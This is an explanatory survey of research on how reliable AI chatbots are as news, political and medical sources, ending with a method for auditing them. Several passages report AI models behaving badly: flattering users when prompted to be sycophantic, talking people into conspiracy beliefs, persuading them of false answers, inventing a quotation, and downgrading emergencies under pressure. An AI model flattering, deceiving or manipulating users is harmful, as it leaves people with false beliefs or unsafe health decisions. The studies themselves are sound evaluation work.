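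The researchers had GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro (itself one of the six chatbots tested) classify all 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot had not found enough relevant material. In another 32.7%, it had found a source on the right subject that gave different details. Only 3.3% came from misreading the right source.

The three models all agreed on only 54.5% of the errors, so the exact percentages are uncertain. "Retrieval" also includes the model's choice of search terms and of which results to use, so a better model could reduce these errors even with the same search engine.

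Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five services. The 12-point gap between English and Hindi is more than twice the 5-point gap in the UNESCO and University College London climate test, though the two tests used different models and questions. Suzgun and colleagues argue that the chatbots understood Hindi well but relied on English pages that gave different details, as happened with the question about Indian merchant mariners.

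This explanation fits many of the errors, but the evidence from citations is weaker than it sounds. English Wikipedia was the site the chatbots cited most for Hindi questions, but it accounted for only 3.1% of those citations. Two features of the test may also have widened the gap. All the questions were sent from servers in the United States, where search engines may favor English pages. BBC Hindi also published more stories about local news, transport and education, topics on which the chatbots scored lower in every language. But the chatbots scored lower on education in Hindi than in other languages, so the choice of stories doesn't explain the whole gap. Repeating the test from servers in India would show how much of the remaining gap comes from server location.

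Licensing affects the comparison between chatbots. The BBC tells AI companies' crawlers not to copy its pages and has threatened legal action against companies that do. A chatbot that complies has to find the same facts elsewhere, which puts it at a disadvantage on questions written from BBC articles. It can still do well, since Claude got 90.4% right without ever citing the BBC. As Stanford HAI notes, however, the BBC is prominent on the web, and chatbots might do worse on stories from less prominent outlets.

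### Questions built on a false premise

People often get a detail wrong when they ask about the news, so Suzgun and colleagues tested how chatbots respond by altering one fact in each of 100 questions from the US and Canada service. In one article, the Center for Progressive Reform said that the White House had begun or completed 53% of the policies in the conservative plan Project 2025. The altered question asked for the figure "according to the Heritage Foundation", and the options included 53% and "Insufficient information to answer".

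The four chatbots in this test got 88% to 96% of ordinary questions right over the same days, but 19% to 70% of the altered questions.

| Chatbot | False premises flagged | Answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

Claude flagged the false premise in 78 cases but answered only 46 correctly, so at least 32 times it flagged the premise and still chose a wrong option. Grok chose the right option without flagging the premise at least 11 times. Suzgun and colleagues conclude that detecting a false premise and finding the right answer are partly separate skills. Grok's search often made up for its failure to detect the premise, while Claude, in their view, detected that something was wrong but couldn't find the alternative or chose the wrong option anyway.

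The scoring may explain part of the gap. The preprint defines a correct response in one place as rejecting the premise or recovering the true facts, and in another as abstaining. Suppose that only "Insufficient information" earns the point in the Project 2025 example. A chatbot that explained that the figure came from a different organization, then chose 53%, would get credit for detecting the mistake but not for its answer, even though its user would be well informed. Another chatbot could earn the point by choosing "Insufficient information" because it found no matching report, without detecting the mistake.

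The test counted a flag even if it appeared only in the model's reasoning, which a user may not see. A free-text version would show whether users get the correction. GPT-5's result is worrying whether or not those flags count, because it accepted the false premise in 64 of 100 cases. It may accept ordinary users' mistakes less often, since the researchers designed these errors to be subtle.

### Open answers graded by journalists and local experts

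News questions usually call for an explanation, and a multiple-choice score can't show whether an explanation is fair or complete. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, reports on a test of free-text answers. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The questions came from real searches, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and "Who is the Pope?"

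271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. An issue counted as significant if it materially affected the quality they were grading. For accuracy, this meant an error that could materially mislead a reader. The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. The most common kind was poor sourcing (31% of answers), followed by inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). One Copilot answer called Francis the current pope and also gave the date of his death.

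Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three chatbots. Most of this difference came from problems with sourcing. All four chatbots had significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of their answers, so treating 76% as Gemini's rate of significant factual errors would overstate that rate more than threefold.

The broadcasters asked each chatbot to use their own articles as sources where possible, and temporarily lifted any technical blocks that kept AI companies out. The Stanford audit did neither. This instruction may have helped the chatbots find reliable material, but it also created opportunities for sourcing errors, for instance when a broadcaster had published little on the question.

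The graders also had an interest in the outcome, because they worked for organizations that compete with chatbots for readers and want more control over how AI companies use their articles. Anonymous grading kept them from favoring one chatbot over another, but it couldn't stop them from being harder on chatbots in general. To check for that, the broadcasters could have mixed in short explanations written by their own staff.

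*Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026) covers more chatbots and more explicitly contested subjects. The researchers tested eight free chatbots in 2025 on 30 topics across 15 countries, including caste in India, secularism in France and the military dictatorship in Argentina. For each topic, one expert wrote a reference paragraph. Other experts used it as a guide when scoring the chatbots' answers from 1 to 5 for neutrality, factuality, balance and tone.

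Most answers were neutral and broadly accurate but lacked important details. On Romania's health system, the chatbots described low spending and staff shortages but mostly left out the hospital fires and infection scandals that dominate public debate there. On French secularism, they often omitted the laws of 2004, 2010 and 2021 on religious symbols, face coverings and "separatism". A reader new to the subject would have no way to notice these omissions.

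The overall score averages the four qualities, which can hide such failures. An answer that scores 5 for neutrality and tone but 3 for factuality and balance averages 4, the same as one that scores 4 on all four. Grok's average of 4.59 and Meta AI's of 3.63 therefore can't be converted into error rates.

Dragomir and colleagues suggest that chatbots serve countries better when there is more English-language material about them. The United Kingdom's score near the top and Indonesia's near the bottom fit this pattern, but Brazil and Egypt had the highest scores for factuality, at 4.38 each. If different experts graded different countries, as their regional specialties suggest, a strict panel could also account for much of the half-point difference between the best-served and worst-served countries.

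### Changes over days, months and years

Suzgun and colleagues' daily scores show little sign that the chatbots changed during the two weeks. GPT-5's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points from day to day. A chatbot with a constant accuracy of 85% would vary by about the same amount just because each day's 150 questions were new:

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 150) ≈ 0.029

A chatbot with a steady average may still answer the same question differently from one day to the next, so an auditor has to ask each question more than once. An early example of this kind of test is *Stochastic lies* (Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues, 2024), which examined how chatbots handled Russian disinformation about the war in Ukraine. It found that the same chatbot, asked the same question again, could debunk a false claim in one run and fail to do so in another.

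In a separate project from its trial on new claims, Full Fact asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report on this benchmark, covers questions that range from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Its staff scored the answers by hand on five criteria:

- factuality, including whether the answer represents the evidence correctly
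- transparency about sources, uncertainty and the difference between fact and opinion
- timeliness, or whether the information is current
- consistency over time and across different wordings
- civic responsibility, which includes balance and not amplifying misinformation

Full Fact found that many answers were accurate and reliable, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind some of the more sensitive questions. There were a few clear inconsistencies, including one model that failed to give a coherent answer. Models also differed in how openly they attributed claims to sources. Some presented old figures or policies as current, and several described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, an error that a consistency check would miss if a chatbot repeated it every day.

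Asking each model the same 22 questions daily for ten weeks produces 1,540 answers per model, which is a lot of evidence about how stable its answers are. But 22 questions are too few to provide much evidence about a model's accuracy on civic questions in general.

When a chatbot's answer to a question asked daily changes, the cause may be chance, an update to the product, a new page on the web or a change in the facts. The pattern of wrong answers can help distinguish these. If a chatbot has a 90% chance of being right each time it answers, it would give about seven wrong answers over 70 days, scattered at random. Seven wrong answers in a row would have only about a one in 10 million chance of happening in any given week, so they would suggest that something in the product or on the web had changed. Asking several times a day and saving the sources the chatbot cites would make it easier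 to tell which.

New information doesn't always improve the whole answer. In Full Fact's trial, Grok at first attributed a made-up quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After the fact check appeared, it corrected that error but said Mamdani was not the mayor.

Over longer periods, testers usually compare different products. In the BBC's first round of tests, using answers from December 2024, 51% of 362 answers had significant issues. In the second, about six months later, 37% of 237 did. That drop is too large to be due to chance alone, but the conditions had changed. The second round used free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity instead of paid ones, which probably made the improvement look smaller, and included fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which probably made it look larger.

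The EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then, OpenAI, Google and others had replaced many of the models tested, so the 45% figure describes chatbots in mid-2025 and is a poor guide to current ones.

NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, has reported a change in the opposite direction. It tests whether chatbots repeat false claims circulating online. Its 2025 audit, *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, found that the share of prompts that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, as the EBU and BBC note. This drop accounts for much of the increase in false answers. If the share of all prompts that produced false information had exactly doubled, the share of *answered* prompts that did so would have risen by only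 38%, because chatbots answered only 69% of prompts in the first year (2 × 0.69 = 1.38).

NewsGuard uses both neutral prompts and leading ones, which are worded as if the false claim were true. Leading prompts are a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, and some people do ask such questions, but including them makes the combined rate depend on the mix. If a chatbot repeats false claims in response to 10% of neutral prompts and 60% of leading ones, its overall rate is 35% when the test has equal numbers of each and 20% when one prompt in five is leading. The samples are also small. With 30 prompts and a true rate of one in three, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points in either direction, and it is wider if several prompts are about the same false claim. Separate rates for each kind of prompt would be more informative, though even less precise.

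### Why the headline error rates differ

Chatbots of similar quality may have a low error rate in one test and a high one in another, because the tests differ in their questions, their grading methods and whether they include any repeats.

| Test | Questions | Grading | Same question repeated? | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzgun and colleagues, ordinary questions | 2,100 on details in BBC articles | Match with the marked option | No | 4% to 31% wrong |
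| Suzgun and colleagues, false premises | 100 altered questions | Match with the marked option | No | 30% to 81% wrong |
| EBU and BBC | 30 from real searches | Journalists look for five kinds of fault | By other broadcasters, mostly in translation | 45% with a significant issue |
| Dragomir and colleagues | 30 contested topics | Experts score four qualities | Many prompts per topic | 3.63 to 4.59 out of 5 |
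| Full Fact's benchmark | 22 on civic subjects | Fact checkers apply five criteria | Daily for ten weeks | Mixed results |

The error rate for the same answers can vary fourfold depending on what counts as an error. The journalists in the EBU and BBC study found an issue of any size in 81% of the answers, a significant issue in 45% and a significant inaccuracy in 20%. A news report could truthfully give any of these figures as the study's result.

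The choice of questions matters about as much. Excluding sourcing problems, the EBU and BBC found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. The first question has one short answer, while the second requires a judgment about events that were still developing. The same chatbots would therefore look much more reliable on a test made up of questions like the first.

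These tests also differ in how easily someone else can repeat them. The Stanford researchers released their code and data, and a program can score new answers cheaply, but the questions test same-day news for only a day. Anyone repeating the study has to write new ones, so a change in the score could come from the questions rather than the chatbots. Full Fact published its questions and benchmark answers, so others can ask the same questions, but a company could also train a model on them. The EBU and BBC say their method takes too much of journalists' time to be used regularly at a larger scale.

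None of these tests used a random sample of the questions people ask chatbots, so none can show how likely an ordinary user is to get a wrong answer. The EBU and BBC came closest by starting from real searches, but they chose the final 30 questions partly because many of the broadcasters had published articles that could answer them. This made them more likely to drop questions that few outlets had covered, on which chatbots are probably less reliable.

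## Trials of what people learn from asking a model

A model that scores well on researchers' complete questions can still leave an ordinary user with a false belief. The user decides what to ask, which details to mention and which parts of the answer to trust. A patient who asks whether a CT scan is safe may not think to mention five earlier scans, and may remember only the reassuring first line of the reply. Researchers measure such effects with randomized trials, which assign people by chance to a chatbot or another source and then compare what the groups believe or can do.

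### Political knowledge

For *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,499 UK adults just after the July 2024 general election. About 13% of eligible voters, or a third of chatbot users, had recently asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs.

The researchers then ran a trial with 1,147 other people. Of these, 584 used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model, and 563 used a search engine. Each person researched two of four subjects (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19), and the other two served as a comparison. Before and after, participants rated their agreement with true and false statements on a scale from 1 to 7. If *T* is agreement with the true statements and *F* is agreement with the false ones, the effect of research is

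*effect* = (change in *T* − change in *F*) on researched subjects − (change in *T* − change in *F*) on the others

Doing research made people's beliefs more accurate, with an effect of 0.26 on a log-odds scale. The changes were small on the original scale. Agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points among chatbot users and 0.08 among search users, and agreement with false ones fell by 0.18 and 0.10. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers estimated a difference of only 0.02 between chatbots and search on the log-odds scale. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with about 20 for search users.

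The title's "as effectively" slightly overstates the evidence. Luettgau and colleagues decided in advance to treat a difference of up to 0.05 in either direction as negligible. To show equivalence, the whole 95% interval would have to fall within that range, but it runs from −0.09 to 0.13. The data are compatible with people learning anywhere from about a third less to about 50% more from chatbots than from search.

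Some of the answer key is also questionable. The claim that renewables provide 50% of UK energy is marked true, but that figure is roughly right for electricity and far too high for energy as a whole. The claim that some scientists have said lockdowns had little effect on death rates is marked false, although some have said so. A chatbot that explained either point correctly would have lowered its user's score.

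In a further study of 1,711 people, the researchers gave GPT-4o some participants' opinions and told it to be as sycophantic as possible. For other participants, they told it to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither version changed belief in true and false statements detectably more or less than ordinary GPT-4o did (a difference of 0.03, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.12).

This is reassuring about one-sided but truthful persuasion, because the persuasive version was allowed to use only accurate information. Models that are allowed to deceive are more dangerous. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), people named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it. The models could talk people into such beliefs. Afterward, the researchers had a model correct its false claims. *Just the Facts* (2026), however,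 reports that dialogues with AI reduce conspiracy beliefs.

### The Oxford medical trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical situations. Participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

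The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on the level of care and significantly worse on conditions, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high. At those odds, if a third of chatbot users named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group did.

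Bean and colleagues used the conversations to find where the losses occurred. In a sample of 30, 16 users left important information out of their first message, and only seven of them mentioned more symptoms later. Across all the conversations, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the model, but many users left it out of their final answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions.

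Of every 100 cases, the models would have named a relevant condition in about 95 if they had seen the full scenario. They named one in about 69 conversations, and users named one in about 34 final answers. The larger drop was between the chatbot's reply and the user's answer. Inconsistent chatbot replies caused some of the trouble. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One reply recommended emergency care, and the other recommended lying down in a dark room.

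The scoring may exaggerate the gap in naming conditions. An answer needed only one match to count as correct, so a model that listed many conditions had more chances than a person who listed one or two. But a longer answer gives no advantage in choosing a single level of care, and people using GPT-4o or Command R+ did significantly worse at that than the models alone.

Tests without human participants didn't predict these failures. The models scored above 80% on exam questions about some conditions for which their users scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

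The conversations took place between August and October 2024, so the models are old, but the researchers write in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health rated more than half of emergencies as able to wait 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases, its advice shifted, mostly toward less urgent care, when family or friends played down the symptoms. The test shows that a newer product can give bad advice, but it doesn't measure how much is lost when real users talk to one. A chatbot that asked good follow-up questions might bring out many of the symptoms that users don't mention.

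### Learning about debated subjects

Few trials cover subjects on which informed people disagree, partly because tests on them are hard to write. Instead of setting a test, Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, asked 194 people to list arguments for and against a proposal, such as banning bottled water, before and after researching it. Those who used a chatbot built on GPT-5 mini added 2.77 new arguments on average, and those who used a search engine added 2.58. The two groups' explanations of their own opinions scored almost the same for coherence and for mentioning several perspectives.

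Given the large standard errors, chatbot users could have gained anywhere from about 0.4 fewer arguments than search users to 0.8 more. Weak and strong arguments also count equally, so a person could score well without learning which side has better evidence. The topics were familiar, and chatbots might help or hurt more on a specialized dispute such as the one about low-dose radiation.

In seven experiments with 10,462 people, reported in *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun found that people who learned from a model's summaries developed shallower knowledge than people who searched the web. In one experiment, described by infoDOCKET (2025), 1,501 readers rated advice that participants had written after their research. The readers didn't know which source each writer had used, but they found the advice based on chatbots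 less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it. Melumad and Yun suggest that a ready-made summary makes learning passive. A person may recognize a fact from a summary and still struggle to explain or use it.

Conversations also shift opinions. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), people's views on policy questions changed by about one point on a 0-to-10 scale after they talked with one of six models. Some of this is probably noise, since people seldom give exactly the same rating twice. The spread of opinions widened slightly, whereas it had narrowed in the deliberative polls used for comparison, in which people discuss issues with each other.

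### Trusting answers that are wrong

Trials of overreliance deliberately give people wrong answers and record how many they accept. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that models seldom expressed uncertainty and warned that this leads people to rely on wrong answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an assistant argued for false answers to scientific reasoning questions. Even when people could see the right answers and the assistant had been wrong four times in a row, it persuaded them 61% of the time. Participants rated the assistants' quality fairly accurately, so recognizing a bad source did not fully protect them from its arguments.

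In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), 77 people did three tasks with a chatbot that researchers had seeded with plausible misinformation. Those who relied heavily on the chatbot tended to skim its replies and paste in whole passages, while more careful users read closely and took only the parts they needed.

According to the summary in *PaperTrail* (2026), explanations in a controlled experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites another experiment in which citations increased trust even when they gave weak support. A patient who sees a link beside a claim about CT scans benefits only if the page supports the claim or the patient opens it.

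### Uncertainty statements and multiple answers

If confident wording misleads people, a chatbot could tell them how sure it is, but the phrasing seems to matter. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier study in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." did.

Villavicencio and colleagues tested more detailed displays of uncertainty. They gave 192 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, each with an AI answer. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words. Everyone could open links and search the web.

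| Display | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Final answers right | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Individual words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays made people significantly more or less accurate. Shading individual words raised agreement with the AI by about six points whether it was right or wrong, so the benefit and the harm canceled out. People who saw scores for reasoning steps did fewer web searches and opened fewer links, perhaps because seeing the scores felt like checking the answer.

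The result depends partly on how often the AI was wrong. If the AI is right on a share *a* of yes-or-no questions, and people agree with a share *r* of its right answers and *w* of its wrong ones, then

*accuracy* = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*)

If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had agreed with it at the same rates, they would have scored about 79% with no display and 84% with shaded words, and the shading would have looked like a success. Yet they would have scored 90% by accepting every answer. An audit should therefore report agreement with right and wrong answers separately, because a display that only makes people more trusting helps when the AI is accurate but hurts when it isn't.

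The displays may also have failed because the scores were poor. The researchers did not select scores for quality, and models are often overconfident when they are wrong. Displays with better-calibrated scores could help more.

Showing people several answers lets them see when a model's answers vary, without asking the model to rate itself. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) gave people one or more AI-written passages that answered the same question, some of them inconsistent with each other. Inconsistencies lowered people's opinion of the AI but improved their understanding of the information, and this benefit was greater with two passages than with three. Showing several answers would help people notice guesses that vary, but if a model repeats the same error, two matching passages could make them more confident in it.

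### Why the results differ

The political and medical trials set different tasks. Someone researching immigration can ask a general question and get a useful answer, while someone with a headache has to know which symptoms to mention and then apply a general answer to their own case. A patient who asks what scientists think about CT scans is more like the immigration researcher, and one deciding whether to have a scan is more like the person with the headache.

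The trials also measured different outcomes. Judging whether a statement is true is easier than naming a condition unprompted or writing advice that others find useful. A chatbot could therefore do as well as web search in the political trial and still leave people with the shallower knowledge that Melumad and Yun found.

The comparison group can change the conclusion even within one trial. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, assigned 1,297 parents to no information, government health materials or one of two versions of GPT-4o that encouraged vaccination. The standard version raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 0.48 standard deviations compared with no information, but the government materials raised it by 0.53, so the chatbot would have looked much more valuable if the trial had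 not included those materials.

The overreliance trials are also compatible with the encouraging results. Most of what people read in the political trial was probably accurate, so trusting it improved their beliefs. Trials that make the AI wrong at least half the time can show how much harm the same trust does when an answer is false, but not how often answers are false in ordinary use.

### Rare errors, lasting effects and missing answer keys

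Trials are too small to find rare but serious errors. If a chatbot gave dangerous advice in one conversation in 10,000, a trial with 600 conversations would have only about a 6% chance of including a case. More than a billion people use chatbots, so such an error could still harm many of them. Even if a trial did include a case, the average result might not show it, because one badly misled person hardly changes an average.

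Most trials also end within an hour. Sehgal and colleagues followed parents for 45 days. By then, neither chatbot had a detectable effect on the parents' intentions, but the government materials still had a modest one. No group reported more vaccinations than the parents who got no information. *The calculator analogy* notes that there are no longitudinal studies yet of the effects of using language models. After a month of asking chatbots, people might be better at spotting errors or might have stopped checking for them.

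A trial on a contested question can measure whether people change their opinions, but not whether they were right to, because there is no agreed answer to check against. For example, researchers could test whether patients learn from a chatbot that regulators assume every dose of radiation adds risk, and that some biologists disagree. They couldn't mark a patient right or wrong for becoming more worried about a CT scan.

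## How to build an audit of a model as a source

Before seeing any answers, an auditor should decide whose questions count, what a good answer contains and how many failures are too many. Otherwise the auditor can easily pick the grading rule that gives the most striking headline. Suppose an audit tests how well a chatbot explains climate science, and one question is how much the Earth warms if carbon dioxide in the air doubles. Climate scientists call the eventual warming, after the oceans have had time to adjust, the equilibrium climate sensitivity. The question suits an audit because a large international assessment has answered it and established researchers have published both lower and higher figures.

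### The users and the claim under test

A testable claim about reliability specifies a product, its users, a subject and a threshold. "This chatbot is reliable" is too vague to test, but an auditor could test whether adults in Britain who use the free app in English get an answer without a material error to at least 95% of their questions about climate change. The auditor would also need to define a material error, perhaps as one that would change what a reader believes about the main point.

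An average can hide a group that gets worse answers, so the auditor might add a minimum, such as 90% accuracy in every language the company advertises. How much an answer has to contain also depends on the users. "About 3°C" may be enough for a pub quiz, but an economist estimating the cost of climate damage needs the whole range.

### Questions from real use

The companies' logs are the best record of what people ask. An auditor without access to them can ask volunteers to donate their chat histories, or collect questions from librarians and teachers. Whoever prepares the questions then has to remove names and other personal details, but should leave in the spelling mistakes, vague wording and wrong assumptions, because the chatbot has to handle these in real use.

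A random sample may contain very few of the questions that matter most. The auditor can draw extra questions of that kind and then weight the results. If *w*ₕ is the share of real use that falls in group *h*, and *a*ₕ is the chatbot's accuracy on that group, then

*overall accuracy* = Σ *w*ₕ*a*ₕ

Suppose a chatbot is right on 95% of routine questions, which make up 90% of use, and on 70% of difficult ones. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.70, or 92.5%. A test with equal numbers of each kind would give 82.5% unless the auditor weighted the results by use. The auditor should also publish the figure for each group, since a user with a difficult question needs to know that accuracy on such questions is 70%.

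### Answer keys for settled and contested questions

For a settled question, two specialists can write the answer key independently, citing their evidence, and a third can resolve any differences. The key should list acceptable alternative answers and the errors that count as material. The auditor can then test the key on a few other specialists. If half of them fail an item, the item is probably wrong.

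The answer key for a contested question needs a list of what a good answer covers and an estimate of how much weight each position deserves. In the climate example, both can start from the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The 2021 summary of its sixth assessment gives a best estimate of 3°C, a "likely" range of 2.5 to 4°C and a "very likely" range of 2 to 5°C. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC wraps up its most in-depth assessment of climate change*, "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" means at least 90%.

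Nicholas Lewis's 2022 reanalysis gives a prominent lower estimate of climate sensitivity, with a median of 2.2°C and a 5–95% range of 1.6 to 3.2°C. *The DOE Challenge to Sherwood's ECS Estimate* (2025) quotes a US Department of Energy report that cites this work. According to the report, Lewis found errors of method, outdated inputs and a subjective choice of starting assumptions in an influential study led by Steven Sherwood. In *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?*, Sherwood and Forest (2024) doubt that anyone has narrowed the range since that study.

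On the other side, Hansen and Kharecha (2025), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, estimate a climate sensitivity of 4.5°C, plus or minus 1°C, and say that the evidence excludes 3°C with more than 99% confidence. They argue partly from the last ice age. Older reconstructions put the Earth about 3.6°C colder then than in preindustrial times, which implied a sensitivity of about 2.4°C. Newer ones put it about 7°C colder at the coldest point, and Hansen and Kharecha derive 4.8°C from that.

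They also argue that pollution particles, which cool the planet, have offset more of the warming than the IPCC thinks. In their calculations, a sensitivity near 3°C reproduces the warming since 1970 if the particles' cooling effect stayed constant until 2005. If that effect grew by half a watt per square meter, the sensitivity has to be about 4.5°C.

Cooper et al. (2026), in *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st century warming*, dispute the kind of inference that Hansen and Kharecha draw from the ice age. They find that the ice sheets over North America amplified temperature changes at the time, so the climate responds less strongly to carbon dioxide today. Their best estimate of climate sensitivity is 2.8°C, with a 66% range of 2.4 to 3.4°C. A good answer would mention this kind of disagreement because it tells the reader why the experts differ.

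Lewis's range ends at 3.2°C and Hansen and Kharecha's begins at 3.5°C, so the two dissenting ranges don't overlap with each other, but both overlap with the IPCC's wider range. An answer of only "estimates vary from 1.6 to 5.5°C" would cover everyone's figures but falsely suggest that somebody had proposed that range.

### Eliciting the weights from a panel

The IPCC's terms don't give exact weights. "Likely" could mean 66% or 95%, though the IPCC used "very likely" only for the wider range, which suggests it would have put the narrower one below 90%. To get usable weights, the auditor can ask a panel of specialists to divide 100 points among "below 2.5°C", "2.5 to 4°C" and "above 4°C".

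Other fields have procedures for expert elicitation. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* says that an assessor has to define the quantity precisely, choose suitable experts, decide how they will express probabilities, review the evidence with them, and run the session in a way that limits biases such as overconfidence. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* sets out a seven-step procedure that can also cover qualitative matters, such as which assumptions an impact assessment model should make. An auditor could use qualitative elicitation to list the points a good answer should cover.

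*Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found that almost none of the available choices of method has much empirical support. It still recommends some, such as preferring experts who know the subject to experts trained in probability. An auditor can follow these recommendations but should not treat the resulting weights as precise measurements.

The choice of panel is the easiest way to distort the result. If the auditor invited Lewis, Hansen and one IPCC author, two of the three panelists would be dissenters. If the auditor invited only IPCC authors, there might be no dissenters. *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts* (Wynes, Davis and colleagues) surveyed 211 IPCC authors about the likelihood of different climate outcomes, so large panels are feasible, but people who wrote an assessment can't check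 it independently.

A fairer method is to draw the panel at random from everyone who has recently published research on climate sensitivity, with at most one person per research group. Dissenters' share of the seats would then roughly match their share of the field. Separately, Lewis and Hansen could each approve a two-sentence statement of their position and the main reason for it, which would go on the coverage list. This would let them control how the key describes their views, but not how much weight those views get.

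The auditor should publish each panelist's answer as well as the average. An average of 70% for the middle range could mean that all the panelists are 70% sure of it, or that 70% of them are certain and the rest reject it. "Specialists think this is probable" would describe the first panel, whereas "most specialists are convinced, but a minority disagree" would describe the second. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold* points out that large differences can reflect different schools of thought, and that it may be best to analyze their effects separately rather than combine them.

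Some panelists may also be unable to give a single probability. *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* tested this for climate sensitivity and found that a non-negligible share of climate scientists made choices that no single set of probabilities could describe. The auditor should therefore let panelists give ranges, such as "between 55% and 80%", and not penalize a model whose weight falls within the panel's range.

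Even a well-chosen panel of experts can be wrong, and the average of 20 members' answers is imprecise. If individual weights for the middle range have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average has a margin of error of about nine points either way. If two chatbots' weights differ by less than that, the auditor has little basis for saying which is better balanced.

### Paraphrases, false premises and pushback

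An auditor might include these three paraphrases:

- How much would the Earth eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled?
- If CO2 doubled and then stayed at that level, how many degrees hotter would the planet end up?
- What is the equilibrium climate sensitivity to a doubling of CO2?

"How much warmer will it be by the time CO2 has doubled?" looks like a fourth version of the same question, but it has a different answer. The best estimate is only about 1.8°C, because the oceans would still be warming at that point. If a chatbot answered "1.8" to this question and "3" to the others, a careless auditor would record a contradiction even though every answer was right.

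To test a false premise, the auditor could ask, "Why did the IPCC lower its best estimate to 2°C in its latest report?" A good answer would give the best estimate as 3°C, and could add that the previous assessment gave none. To test pushback, the auditor could reply to the chatbot's answer with "I don't think that's right. I've read that it can't be more than 1.5°C." The chatbot should keep its estimate and could point out that 1.5°C is below even Lewis's 5–95% range. The auditor should also push in the other direction, for example by claiming that Hansen has proved the answer is 4.5°C, and should challenge wrong answers as well as right ones.

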